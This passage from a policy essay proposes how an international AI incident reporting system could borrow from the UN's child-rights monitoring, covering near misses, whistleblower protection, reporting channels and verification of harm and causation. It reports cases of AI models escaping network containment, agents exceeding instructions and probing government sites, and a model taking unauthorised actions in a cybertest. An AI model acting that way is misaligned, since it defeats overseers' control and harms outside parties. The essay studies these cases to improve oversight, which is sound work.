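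Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which track their fraud losses and escalate when the losses pass an agreed limit. AI companies would measure the rate of a harm and report an abnormal rise. This would require shared definitions, which do not exist yet. For example, Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential" in Claude conversations, which only partly overlaps with OpenAI's risk factors. People might also come to accept the starting level as normal, however bad it is. For now, companies could publish these rates separately from the incident count. A suicide or hospital admission that someone plausibly links to a chatbot would still count as an incident.

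Military use is the hardest exclusion to defend, since some of the worst harms may occur there. But armed forces classify the evidence, and many governments would probably refuse to join a system that covered their targeting software. A realistic first version would therefore exclude combat. It could still ask UN country task forces to pass on what they learn about AI's role when a child is killed, though this would not cover adult civilians. The exclusion should depend on how the AI is used, not who bought it, so that an AI dosing error in an army hospital would still count.

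### A near miss at OpenAI

The OECD's definitions separate an AI incident, which causes actual harm, from an AI hazard, which "could plausibly lead" to harm. Near misses count as hazards. They are worth reporting because they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. Aviation authorities already investigate them without assigning blame. But almost any software bug could plausibly lead to harm, and the companies that look hardest for near misses would have the most to report.

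An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 is a useful test case. A research model training on a search task was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. On 20 September it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October with the internet blocked.

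None of these accounts describes injury or damage, so a rule that requires actual harm would miss the event. Under the eight questions, the answer depends on what counts as losing control. If a model loose on the internet for a short time counts, the event is escalated immediately, as state-sponsored espionage is. If it doesn't, the event leads to an alert under the near-miss question. An alert seems right, because OpenAI stopped the run but other developers needed to check for the same weakness. It would also match how Gomez and colleagues treated the coding agent, which they classed as a loss-of-control case but did not escalate.

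OpenAI's explanation suggests a more precise rule. The company's safety case, meaning its argument that the training was safe enough to run, relied on the model having no route to the live internet, and on monitoring to catch it if it found one. The rule could require developers to report a near miss whenever an AI system gets past a safeguard that their safety case relies on, but not when the safeguard blocks the attempt. Regulators could check the event against a document that the company wrote beforehand, which is easier than arguing about what might plausibly have happened. But a company with a vague safety case would have little to report, so the system would also need a minimum list of safeguards.

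The rule is harder to apply to other events that OpenAI was reviewing at the time, described in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Agents went beyond their instructions by taking public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere. They do not appear to have broken through any safeguard, so this event would probably not need to be reported. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for accessing government data, though they gathered only public information. This event comes closer to requiring a report, and a short confidential one seems worthwhile to find out whether the same thing has happened elsewhere.

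The reporting system should keep a confidential record of near misses, separate from its count of harms. Otherwise, a company that found and reported ten near misses would look more dangerous than one that never checked for them.

### A short list of reportable events

Most of the harms in the proposed list below come from the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, but are narrowed to things a monitor could check. This narrowing is needed because Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction free to interpret "serious", so two countries could classify the same event differently. The list also includes a limited category for near misses.

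| Reportable event | What it would cover | What would stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | A death, a lasting disability, or a physical or mental injury that needs hospital treatment, where AI plausibly contributed | Milder distress; slow harms that companies report as rates |
| Loss of an essential service | A failure in emergency care, health, power, water or payments that endangers life or lasts more than 24 hours | Short outages that a backup handles |
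| Wrongful detention or loss of support | Someone is jailed, deported, or loses income or housing because of an AI error | Smaller mistakes that officials promptly correct |
| Sexual images of real people | An AI service produces sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent | Images of fictional adults |
| Intrusion into computer systems | An AI agent, or a person relying heavily on one, breaks into another organisation's systems | Blocked attempts |
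| Safeguard failure (near miss) | A system gets past a safeguard in its safety case, a model's weights leak, or a model gives real help with a weapon of mass destruction | Failures confined to a test designed to provoke them |

The Hugging Face breach would count as an intrusion, and OpenAI's September event as a safeguard failure.

The list replaces the EU's broad category of breaches of fundamental rights law with specific harms. Gomez and colleagues argue that the EU category is impractical until someone translates it into signs that a developer could observe in its own data. The narrower list omits discrimination in hiring, although that can do serious damage to people's lives. It also omits influence campaigns, even though two of them led to escalation in the stress tests. Intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors uncovered the Russian operations, which company records alone would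 not have revealed. The system should still accept reports of hiring discrimination and influence campaigns as "other harms" and review the list every few years.

### An invented case: late ambulances

The following case is invented. A company in country B runs ambulance dispatch in B and in neighbouring country C. It uses an AI agent, made by a developer in country A, to decide which ambulance goes to which call. In one month, 40 reports allege that the agent delayed someone's care. In nine of them, the patient died.

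The nine deaths are reportable immediately as alleged harms. The other 31 reports need to be sorted by severity. A stroke patient who waited an hour and can no longer speak has suffered a serious injury. An hour's wait with a sprained ankle would not qualify if the patient then went home, in line with the UN's practice of counting a delay only when it threatens life. The minor cases should still stay on file because they may have the same cause and could help identify which districts or times of day are affected. The result would be one linked incident with nine alleged deaths and some number of alleged serious injuries.

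None of this proves that the agent was at fault. Patients also die waiting for ambulances that human dispatchers send, and the company might have had fewer crews that month. But the system would require only reasonable suspicion for a report, since more people could die during the wait for proof.

The case should become international when there is a reasonable suspicion that the fault lies in the agent itself, and either another country uses the agent or fixing it requires foreign help. A foreign developer alone should not be enough, because most countries import their AI and nearly every incident would qualify. Here, another country uses the agent and fixing it requires foreign help, so the first credible report of a death caused by a suspected fault in the agent would be enough for B to alert A and C. No one should wait for deaths in both B and C. Once alerted, C could put human dispatchers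 back in charge, and A could ask the developer who else uses the same version.

Under the eight questions, the case would move from an alert to full escalation if nine deaths count as severe harm, which they presumably would. If the cause turned out to be a faulty street map used only in B, the alert could end and the deaths would remain in B's national records.

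## Collecting reports and protecting the people who make them

A reporting system depends on people who know about a harm and are willing to describe it. Witnesses in a war may fear for their lives, while an engineer at an AI company is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit. The company may also fear the consequences of reporting. The UN has detailed rules for protecting witnesses, but it does not need the accused party to come forward, so it offers less guidance on how to address a company's fears.

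### How the UN gathers information

Almost anyone can alert the country task force, but only people trained in the mechanism are supposed to do the monitoring. Human rights and child protection officers look for violations as part of their jobs. A sanitation engineer who hears about a violation should pass the news on without taking a statement. Local groups that stay out of the task force for their own safety can still help monitors reach a village. Under the United Nations field manual, the task force should also tell its sources what came of their information, because otherwise they lose the motivation to continue.

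Before an interview, the monitor explains what the information is for, and must not promise that it will improve the child's situation. The monitor also asks for consent to share the account and explains which parts would be shared. If the UN wants to raise one child's case with outsiders, it may need separate consent, preferably in writing. In a small village where people gather to listen, the monitor has to tell them that nothing they say there can stay confidential. The monitor stops the interview if anyone's safety is in doubt.

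The child's name can stay with the organization that took the statement. When the risk is high, codes replace the names of monitors and their organizations, and sometimes the names of victims and witnesses. The list that matches codes to names is kept in a different place. Monitors should avoid tape recorders and write up their notes once they are somewhere safe. They may not give personal information to the government unless the person has asked for help with the case and agreed to share the information.

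These precautions make people safer, but they do not produce a representative sample. The manual warns that relying on people who come forward can bias the data, and tells task forces to look for what they may be missing. It also warns that rewards attract false reports. Where a programme for former child soldiers offers attractive benefits, families may falsely claim that a child belonged to an armed group. Witnesses may slant their accounts towards the side they support, and fighters sometimes wear an enemy's uniform to shift the blame.

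An AI reporting system would have similar problems. Some people would invent injuries to claim money from a compensation fund, and a company could file complaints about a competitor's model. People who never learn that an algorithm handled their case would not report at all, so the body would have to look for their cases in court records and benefit appeals.

### Who would know about an AI harm

The sources below are an attempt to translate the UN's network of contacts to AI.

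| Source | What they might notice | What could stop or distort their reports |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Failed tests, internal alarms, a decision to release anyway | Fear of dismissal, confidentiality agreements |
| Users and families | A harmful answer, a lost benefit, a death | Not knowing that AI was involved, or blaming it wrongly |
| Companies building on someone else's model | The same fault across many customers | Dependence on the developer |
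| Outside researchers | Flaws that appear under testing | Legal threats, the appeal of a dramatic finding |
| Hospitals | Several patients with the same story | Lack of time; the hospital may be the deployer |
| Insurers | Clusters of similar claims | Client confidentiality |
| Governments | Failures in public services, attacks from abroad | Secrecy, loyalty to a national company |

Evidence from older industries suggests that sources supplying only a small share of reports are still worth having. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, reviews incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It cites a study estimating that US aviation's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial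 aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had also filed.

People rarely go to a regulator first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A hotline for AI harms would therefore miss most complaints unless companies also had to forward the serious ones. The company that runs a chatbot or a hospital's software would usually hear about a problem first, and the developer of the underlying model might never learn of it.

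In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily under clear guidelines, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own easily accessible channel. CSET argues that each channel is inadequate alone. In American healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. CSET wants one authority to set common minimum requirements and an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents.

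There are strong reasons to have several reporting channels, but there can be too many. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, and that some of these requirements duplicate each other. A better model is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of everything from chemical spills to railway accidents and sends each to the right agency, so the person reporting needs only one contact.

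Most reports to an international body should come through governments, which can filter out local problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires a country to have a national reporting system before it joins the agency's international one. That requirement would be too strict for AI because many countries have no reporting duty of their own. The international body should also take reports directly from people who have nowhere to report in their own country or who distrust their government.

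### What protects a whistleblower in 2026

The EU has the most developed system. Its AI Office runs an online whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to the developers of general-purpose models, or to companies whose AI systems the office supervises. Investigators often cannot question anonymous sources further, but this tool lets people stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally reports back within three months on what it has done. These updates would satisfy the UN manual's advice about keeping sources informed.

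Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has automatically protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. The protection extends to contractors and suppliers, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may be late in applying it.

Everyone else in the EU has to give a name. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes separate channels for the general public and for companies that build products on another company's model. The Commission keeps personal data from the company channel for ten years after it closes a case, and the developer accused in the complaint can get access to the file, so a small firm might hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the public channel excludes the duties of general-purpose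 model developers, including the duty to report serious incidents. A user who believes that a developer hid a death therefore cannot report it there. An independent researcher with no professional connection to the developer probably cannot use the whistleblower tool either.

The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that most protections for private-sector workers cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, but many AI dangers are legal. The paper gives the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's models might escape a test and warned the government before the Hugging Face breach. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing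 to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

A Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect AI workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if nobody had broken the law. Its sponsor, Chuck Grassley, introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that was nearly identical but also covered contractors. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for the bill in October. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills.

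State law fills some of the gap. California's SB 53 protects workers who warn about safety, but Sayidali and colleagues note that the danger must reach the law's threshold for catastrophe. An employee who warned that a product had killed one patient would have to rely on another law for protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed which workers qualify. New York protects a wider range of disclosures than most states, and in September 2026 its attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

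Staff at organizations that deploy AI need protection too. The US Department of Veterans Affairs let a worker go after his data showed that an AI tool was harming veterans' claims, even though it had approved his blog post. The department later tried and failed to block the whistleblower (Santiago, 2026, *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*).

An international body could keep coded records, as the UN does, but it could not stop an employer from firing someone for making a report. Only national law can do that, so governments that join should have to protect anyone who reports an event on the system's list, even if the event is a single death. The body would also need to withhold details that could identify a source, such as a quotation from a log that only three engineers saw.

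### Trade secrets and dangerous details

After an incident, other countries need to know what happened, which version of the system was running, who was hurt and what stopped the harm. Much of this is not secret, though companies will object that incident reports expose their technology. The developer can keep its source code and model weights confidential, much as a charity withholds a child's name, provided that it preserves them for whoever checks the report. It should not be able to use secrecy to hide that the harm occurred. Manufacturers of ordinary products have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects from the public, as Wei and Heim describe.

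Security details need different treatment because publishing them can cause harm. The Hugging Face breach exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and anyone who had read a full account before the flaw was fixed could have tried the same attack. Security researchers usually tell the affected company first and publish once it has had time to fix the problem. An AI reporting system could do the same and set a fixed date for reconsidering whatever it withholds. Before publishing, it should confidentially warn other companies that run the same software. The shared record should never include instructions that would help someone make a weapon.

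### Would companies stop reporting?

The most serious objection to borrowing from the UN is that a public list of offenders could sharply reduce the number of reports. A company that expects an honest report to put it on the list may investigate less, write less down and call the event a minor fault. The UN mostly avoids this problem because the armies it names are not its main witnesses, whereas AI companies would be both the main witnesses and the parties named.

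Some research supports the objection. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Other work they cite found that companies worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Mandatory reporting can make this worse, because a company that avoids learning about an incident has nothing to report.

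But the physicians were talking about their own reports, and companies may behave differently when the law requires them to report. One analysis estimated that manufacturers, acting under legal duties, submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. Companies therefore do report under a mandate, though this figure doesn't show how many incidents they leave out. A 2023 study by Kesari found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, perhaps because the duty pushed companies to improve their security. The threat of consequences probably makes some reports less candid, but it can also prevent harm, so a designer has to decide which effect matters more for each kind of event.

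Wei and Heim call these two goals learning and accountability, and found that few systems serve both. A system's goal is the first of seven dimensions in their framework for describing reporting systems. The table applies the framework to the UN mechanism and to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an American scheme they describe as the gold standard for voluntary reporting.

| Dimension | UN mechanism | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
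|---|---|---|
| Goal | Accountability, and care for victims | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Almost anyone, to a UN-led task force | Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Violations of children's rights | Safety problems |
| How far the danger got | Harm that has happened | Hazards and near misses |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for witnesses | Voluntary |
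| Reporter's identity | Confidential | Confidential, then removed from the report |
| What follows | Checking, publication, pressure on the parties | Safety warnings to the industry |

The two systems differ on nearly every row, which is a good reason not to merge them.

### What aviation does, and where it stops working

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, chose the space agency NASA to run the reporting scheme. NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences, so they have less reason to fear it. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975, and some revealed hazards that no other source had. The FAA also involved the industry in the design from the beginning, which helped win the industry's trust.

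A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and has no power to regulate. Airlines and manufacturers have a reason to cooperate because they can take part in its inquiries and learn what it finds. US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can still sue using other evidence.

Some incident reporting in aviation is compulsory, which people who recommend aviation as a model for AI sometimes forget. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions. There is also a voluntary scheme, but FAA regulations exclude accidents and criminal offences from its protection. The FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, so a pilot who misheard an instruction can report it safely, but one who deliberately ignored it cannot.

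These exclusions matter for AI because some companies will have known about the danger. When US road safety officials asked car manufacturers about possible defects, some denied that there were any, gave confusing answers or insisted that the problem had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its vehicles for that problem. Offering confidentiality to a company that behaves like this would protect the concealment without helping anyone learn from it.

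The aviation model may not work for AI, even for reporting honest mistakes. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 American railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. A regulator that depends on a few powerful companies for voluntary reports may also become too friendly with them.

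### Three ways to design the channels

A company deciding whether to report an incident can compare the cost of reporting with the risk of being caught. Suppose reporting would cost it a certain amount in bad publicity, while staying silent would cost it that amount plus a fine, but only if someone found out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine must be more than nine times the publicity cost for reporting to be cheaper on average. With a 50% chance, it only has to be larger than the publicity cost. This calculation leaves out conscience and respect for the law, but it explains why whistleblowers and hospitals matter so much. They raise the chance of discovery, so reporting can be the cheaper choice even without enormous fines.

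The simplest design is **one channel**, in which the same body receives every report and can use any of them as a basis for naming. Staff would see near misses and deaths together, which makes it easier to spot a common cause, and no company could choose an easier route. But each near miss would become possible evidence against the company that found it, so companies would look less hard for near misses and have lawyers write their reports. One channel suits events that outsiders are likely to discover anyway, such as a hospital death or a long power cut.

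A second design uses **two channels**. Reports of serious harm are mandatory and can lead to public findings, while near misses are reported in confidence to a body that cannot punish anyone. Companies can then be more candid about faults that have not hurt people. But they also have a reason to disguise a harm as a near miss, or to report it confidentially first and claim that the facts are now protected. The rules would have to protect only the report, leaving investigators free to use the same facts if they find them elsewhere. The confidential body would also need permission to disclose reports when people are in immediate danger, and companies should know this before they report.

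The third possibility is **protection that lapses if a party conceals information**. A company that reports promptly and fully gets a benefit, such as a lower fine or a promise that nobody will use its report against it. It loses the benefit if it destroys logs, leaves out injuries it knows about or punishes staff for speaking. This makes silence riskier, particularly when employees have their own reporting channel. A new US Justice Department programme that pays for tips about criminal fraud creates similar pressure, because companies want to reach the government before a whistleblower does. But Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* quotes experts who warn that hurrying an internal investigation can backfire. A company might also see the promise as worthless if officials can later describe any omission as concealment.

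The best arrangement for AI is probably two reporting channels, one for actual harm and one for near misses, each with protections that a company can lose. A company that promptly reported a death could receive a smaller penalty, and the public record could note that it came forward. It should not receive immunity or be allowed to keep the death out of the record. A near-miss report would stay confidential unless the company had lied in it or hidden actual harm.

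The lapse rule should require proof that the company knew what it was leaving out. First reports are often wrong, and a company that has three days to file one should be able to correct it without penalty. Employees should keep their protection whatever their employer does, and even if an honest suspicion turns out to be mistaken.

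## Verifying what happened and who caused it

Under the UN's written standard, a single witness can be enough to verify a report. The harder tasks are reaching witnesses and working out which armed force was responsible. An AI reporting body could telephone most of its witnesses, but it would find it harder to establish what the software did and whose decisions led to the harm.

### How the UN checks a report

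A monitor first assesses the source. Under the United Nations field manual, victims, eyewitnesses and perpetrators are primary sources. Supporting evidence can come from relatives, teachers, doctors and journalists who know about the event but did not see it, and from police reports, autopsy records and photographs. The manual ranks first-hand testimony above second-hand information in every case. This is too simple, because a surgeon who removed a bullet may know more about the injury than a witness who was hiding. Stress, a witness's age, the passage of time and dishonesty can distort testimony, according to the manual.

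The monitor next cross-checks the testimony. When the fourteen-year-old boy in the district hospital says a militia made him carry ammunition, the monitor might compare his account with another boy's, then ask a security specialist whether the militia was in the area at the time. If the boy does not know his date of birth, the monitor can estimate his age by asking about his siblings, when he finished primary school, or which child nearby looks the same age. The monitor should ask important questions more than once, in different words, and follow up any contradictions.

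The monitor then judges whether the account is credible, and the most useful question is "How do you know?" If the boy says the men belonged to a particular militia, the monitor asks whether he recognised their uniforms, heard them talking or learned it from someone else. For an attack, the monitor asks where the witness was standing and whether it was dark. The monitor needs to identify only the militia, though a commander's name would help anyone who later tried to hold him to account.

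Several sources are ideal. If there is only one primary source, the information must meet three conditions:

1. It comes directly from a victim, a perpetrator or an eyewitness.
2. A trained and reliable monitor has judged it credible.
3. Someone designated by the task force has verified it.

The third condition is circular as written, because it defines verified information partly as information that someone has verified. In practice, it means that a second person reviews the file.

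If the task force finds a police, medical or government document credible, it may accept that document in place of the interview, especially in cases of sexual violence, where another interview could harm the child. Credible information that still isn't verified can be labelled "alleged" or "subject to verification". The task force's co-chairs must endorse all information before it goes to headquarters, and the UN's most senior official in the country and the Secretary-General are both accountable for its accuracy.

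The warring parties do none of this checking. A soldier's description of what his unit did counts as primary evidence, but his army has no say in whether the UN accepts it. The same division would suit AI reporting. A company's engineers could be excellent witnesses, and the company should be able to hand over records and point out errors in a draft, but people outside the company should make the finding.

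### How this differs from criminal proof

The UN does not have to identify an individual perpetrator, whereas a prosecutor has to prove a case against a particular person, usually beyond reasonable doubt. No defence lawyer questions the boy, as one could at a trial. The manual gives no numerical level of certainty and relies on the monitor's "reasonable sound judgment". It also calls for verification "to the highest standards", because accusing an armed force can have serious political consequences, but that requirement is hard to reconcile with accepting one witness.

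The lower standard of proof still makes sense for the UN's purposes. Officials may need to act on the boy's account within days to get other children released, and one mistaken case in a yearly total of thousands does less damage than sending an innocent person to prison. An AI reporting body would handle fewer cases, and one mistaken finding could ruin a small company, so it should require more evidence when the consequences are more serious. One credible account could justify warning other countries about a product, but a finding against a company should require at least one source outside the company's control and one outside the complainant's.

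### What the Gaza figures count

The UN's 2026 annual report shows how much a verified count can leave out. In 2025 the UN verified the killing of 2,668 Palestinian children in Gaza. It was still checking reports of another 4,588 killings there, and of 346 children maimed in Israel. If every pending report from Gaza proved true, the number of killings would be 7,256, or 2.7 times the verified figure.

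The UN had also not finished deciding who was responsible for the killings it had verified. It had attributed 150 of the 2,668 to Israeli forces and was still working on the other 2,518, although the report says that explosive weapons used by Israeli forces caused most of the incidents. It had got much further with injuries, attributing 2,760 of 2,921 maimings of Palestinian children in Gaza and the West Bank to Israeli forces. The report does not explain the difference. The UN may be confident about the overall pattern of killings without having decided who caused each death.

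Some news coverage lost this distinction between verified and attributed harms. ABC News' *UN reports record violations of children in conflict* (2026), an Associated Press story, stated that the UN had verified that Israeli forces killed all 2,668 children. It also attributed 12,445 violations to Israeli forces, but that was the total for every party in Israel and the Palestinian territories. The UN had attributed 9,465 of them to Israeli forces. The UN's wording made the first mistake easy to make, because its sentence names Israeli forces straight after the figure of 2,668 and then puts "150" in brackets. An AI reporting body could avoid this by publishing verified harms and attributed harms in separate columns.

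The UN attributes the incomplete count to severe access problems and intense fighting. Monitors who cannot reach a bombed street cannot interview the neighbours, and a destroyed hospital may have no records left. Elsewhere, the UN lost capacity to verify violations when funding fell and its peace operations shrank in Mali, Sudan and part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A lower count in such places may reflect a loss of monitors rather than a fall in the number of children harmed.

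This gives armies an incentive to keep monitors out, because doing so can lower their verified totals. An AI company could similarly lower its total by deleting its logs. The reporting body should therefore publish alleged harms next to verified ones, with the reason each case remains unverified. A hospital losing a file is very different from a company refusing to supply its logs. A refusal does not prove that the harm happened, but readers should know about it, particularly if governments have not given the body the power to demand the records.

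The UN's total for 2025 includes incidents from earlier years that the UN verified only in 2025. An AI reporting body should record both the date of the harm and the date of verification, so that readers don't mistake an increase in investigations for an increase in harm.

### Three separate findings

The UN often knows that a child was hurt without knowing who did it. In Afghanistan in 2025, it verified that 390 children were killed or maimed and attributed 284 of these casualties to unidentified perpetrators. Mines, improvised bombs and other explosive devices were the main cause of child casualties there, and it can be hard to tell who planted a mine. In Haiti, the UN also used the "unidentified" category for 92 children caught in crossfire between the police and gangs.

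An AI reporting body would need to make three findings and keep them apart:

1. **The event happened.** For example, a patient waited an hour for an ambulance and died.
2. **An AI system contributed.** The system sent the wrong ambulance, and this made the wait longer.
3. **A named actor was responsible.** The developer released a faulty update, or the deployer ignored warnings about it.

OpenAI revealed its role in the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A reporting body that waited until it could say who caused the breach would have published nothing during those five days, when a warning could have helped other companies.

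Confidence also falls from one finding to the next. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that a harmful event happened, 80% sure that AI contributed if it did, and 70% sure that a particular company was responsible if AI contributed. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. The investigators have good evidence of harm, but if they accused the company, they would have about an even chance of being wrong.

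The second finding needs a clear test of causation. Sidhu and colleagues compare several definitions of a serious incident, including the EU's, which covers an event that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Such broad wording is useful for deciding what to report but too loose for a verified finding. If a hospital's AI scheduling system moves an appointment and a bus hits the patient on the way there, the system has indirectly led to the injury, but nobody would learn anything from recording it as an AI harm.

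A better test would require both that the harm would probably have been avoided or been milder if the system had behaved differently, and that the system's behaviour made that kind of harm more likely. The bus accident meets the first condition but not the second, because moving appointments to Tuesdays does not make bus accidents more common. A dispatch system that sends a distant ambulance when a closer one is free could meet both.

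Some cases will stay unresolved under this test. If a chatbot encourages a man to stop taking his medication and he later kills himself, the saved conversation can prove what the chatbot wrote. Investigators could also ask his doctor and family about his earlier health, but they might still be unable to tell whether he would have lived without the conversation. In that case, the record should list the chatbot's advice as verified and its contribution to the death as alleged.

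For the third finding, "responsible" should mean that an actor's decision or failure contributed to the harm, not that the actor committed a crime or owes compensation. More than one actor can be responsible, so if a developer's fault and a deployer's carelessness both contributed, the record should name both roles. The UN's treatment of crossfire in Haiti is a poor model because the label "unidentified" obscures that the UN knew which sides were shooting.

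### Building the evidence

The UN's types of evidence have rough equivalents in AI. The comparison below is an inference, since the field manual does not discuss software.

| Evidence in an AI case | UN counterpart | What it can help establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts from affected people and operators | Victims and eyewitnesses | What happened, and how people used the system | Witnesses may not know that AI was involved |
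| Medical or financial records | Hospital and autopsy records | The harm and its timing | They rarely show what the AI did |
| Logs of requests and of the system's actions | Shell casings and photographs | The system's part in the event | The company usually holds them, and they may have gaps |
| Model version, instructions and permissions | Uniforms and unit markings | Which product was running, and who configured it | A product can change while its name stays the same |
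| Repeated tests of the system | None | Whether the system can behave this way | They cannot prove that it did so on the day |
| Internal records and admissions | Official acknowledgement | Who knew about a danger, and who approved the release | The company chooses what to write down |

Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need both technical and organisational records. The technical records include how users interacted with the system, what its agents did, and any changes to their tasks or permissions. The organisational records include design changes after release, the safeguards in place, the company's assumptions about risk, and who had to approve decisions. Logs may show that an agent deleted a patient's file, but investigators would need the organisational records to learn that, a week earlier, a manager had given it permission to delete files.

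The developer and the deployer may each hold only part of this information. A hospital might know what its doctor typed, while the developer knows which version of the model answered. Sidhu and colleagues note that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the text that users give a model. Systems made of several agents are even harder to investigate, because the way agents store their memories may prevent an investigator from tracing one agent's mistake back to another agent's message. Investigators would have to collect each company's records and match them by time.

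Companies may delete logs on a short schedule to save space or protect privacy, so once a serious report is made, the developer and deployer should have to keep everything relevant. They could also send the reporting body a cryptographic hash of each log, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Altering the log would change its hash, so the body could confirm months later that the log was still the same without having held a copy. The hash would not show whether the log was complete when the hash was calculated.

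The companies must also save the exact system that was running, not just the model, because a developer can change a chatbot's hidden instructions, safety filters or access to other software without changing the name customers see. Storing these records raises privacy concerns, because logs may contain other people's messages. Investigators should normally get only the records for the people and period involved, and should protect them as carefully as a source's name.

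### Reproducing the behaviour

Rerunning a system under the same conditions is the one test with no real equivalent in war, but it can easily mislead. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

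That is a rate of about 21%. If each run were independent, an investigator who repeated the test once would have a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With ten runs, the chance of missing the behaviour would still be about 10%, and it would take 13 runs to get below 5%. For a fault that appears once in a thousand runs, getting below 5% would take about 3,000. If a company tries something twice and reports that it "could not reproduce the problem", that is therefore very weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

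The test conditions also have to match those of the incident. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. Someone who tested the released version offline might never have seen the behaviour. Conversely, a fault that appears only with the safeguards off may not explain an injury to an ordinary customer. Investigators also need to keep their own tests away from real people, which the original test did not do.

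### When two sources are really one

If the same team wrote a company's incident report and its letter to a regulator from the same logs, any mistake in the logs will appear in both, so the letter does not independently confirm the report. A deployer's report can have the same problem if the deployer copied its figures from the developer's dashboard.

Suppose investigators think a report has a 30% chance of being true before they look at the evidence. They then find a source that is four times as likely to support the report if it is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 4).

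To update the estimate, the investigators convert 30% into odds by dividing 0.3 by 0.7, which gives about 0.43. They multiply this by 4 to get 1.71, then divide 1.71 by 2.71 to turn the odds back into a probability of 0.63. A second source that is equally good and independent multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 6.86, which raises the probability to 0.87. If the second source only copied the first, the probability stays at 0.63.

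| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| One source | 1.71 | 0.63 |
| Two sources, the second a copy | 1.71 | 0.63 |
| Two independent sources | 6.86 | 0.87 |

These numbers are illustrative, and investigators will rarely know the true ratios. But the same reasoning helps them weigh company statements. A company might deny a harm whether or not it happened, so a routine denial barely changes the odds. An admission is much stronger evidence, because few companies would admit to a harm they had not caused.

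The example also shows that a strict threshold can exclude many true reports. If a reporting body counted cases as verified only if their probability was at least 0.85, every case at 0.63 would stay alleged, even though about 63 in 100 such reports would be true. Leaving these cases out of the verified count may be fair to the companies, but treating them as if they had not happened would badly understate the harm.

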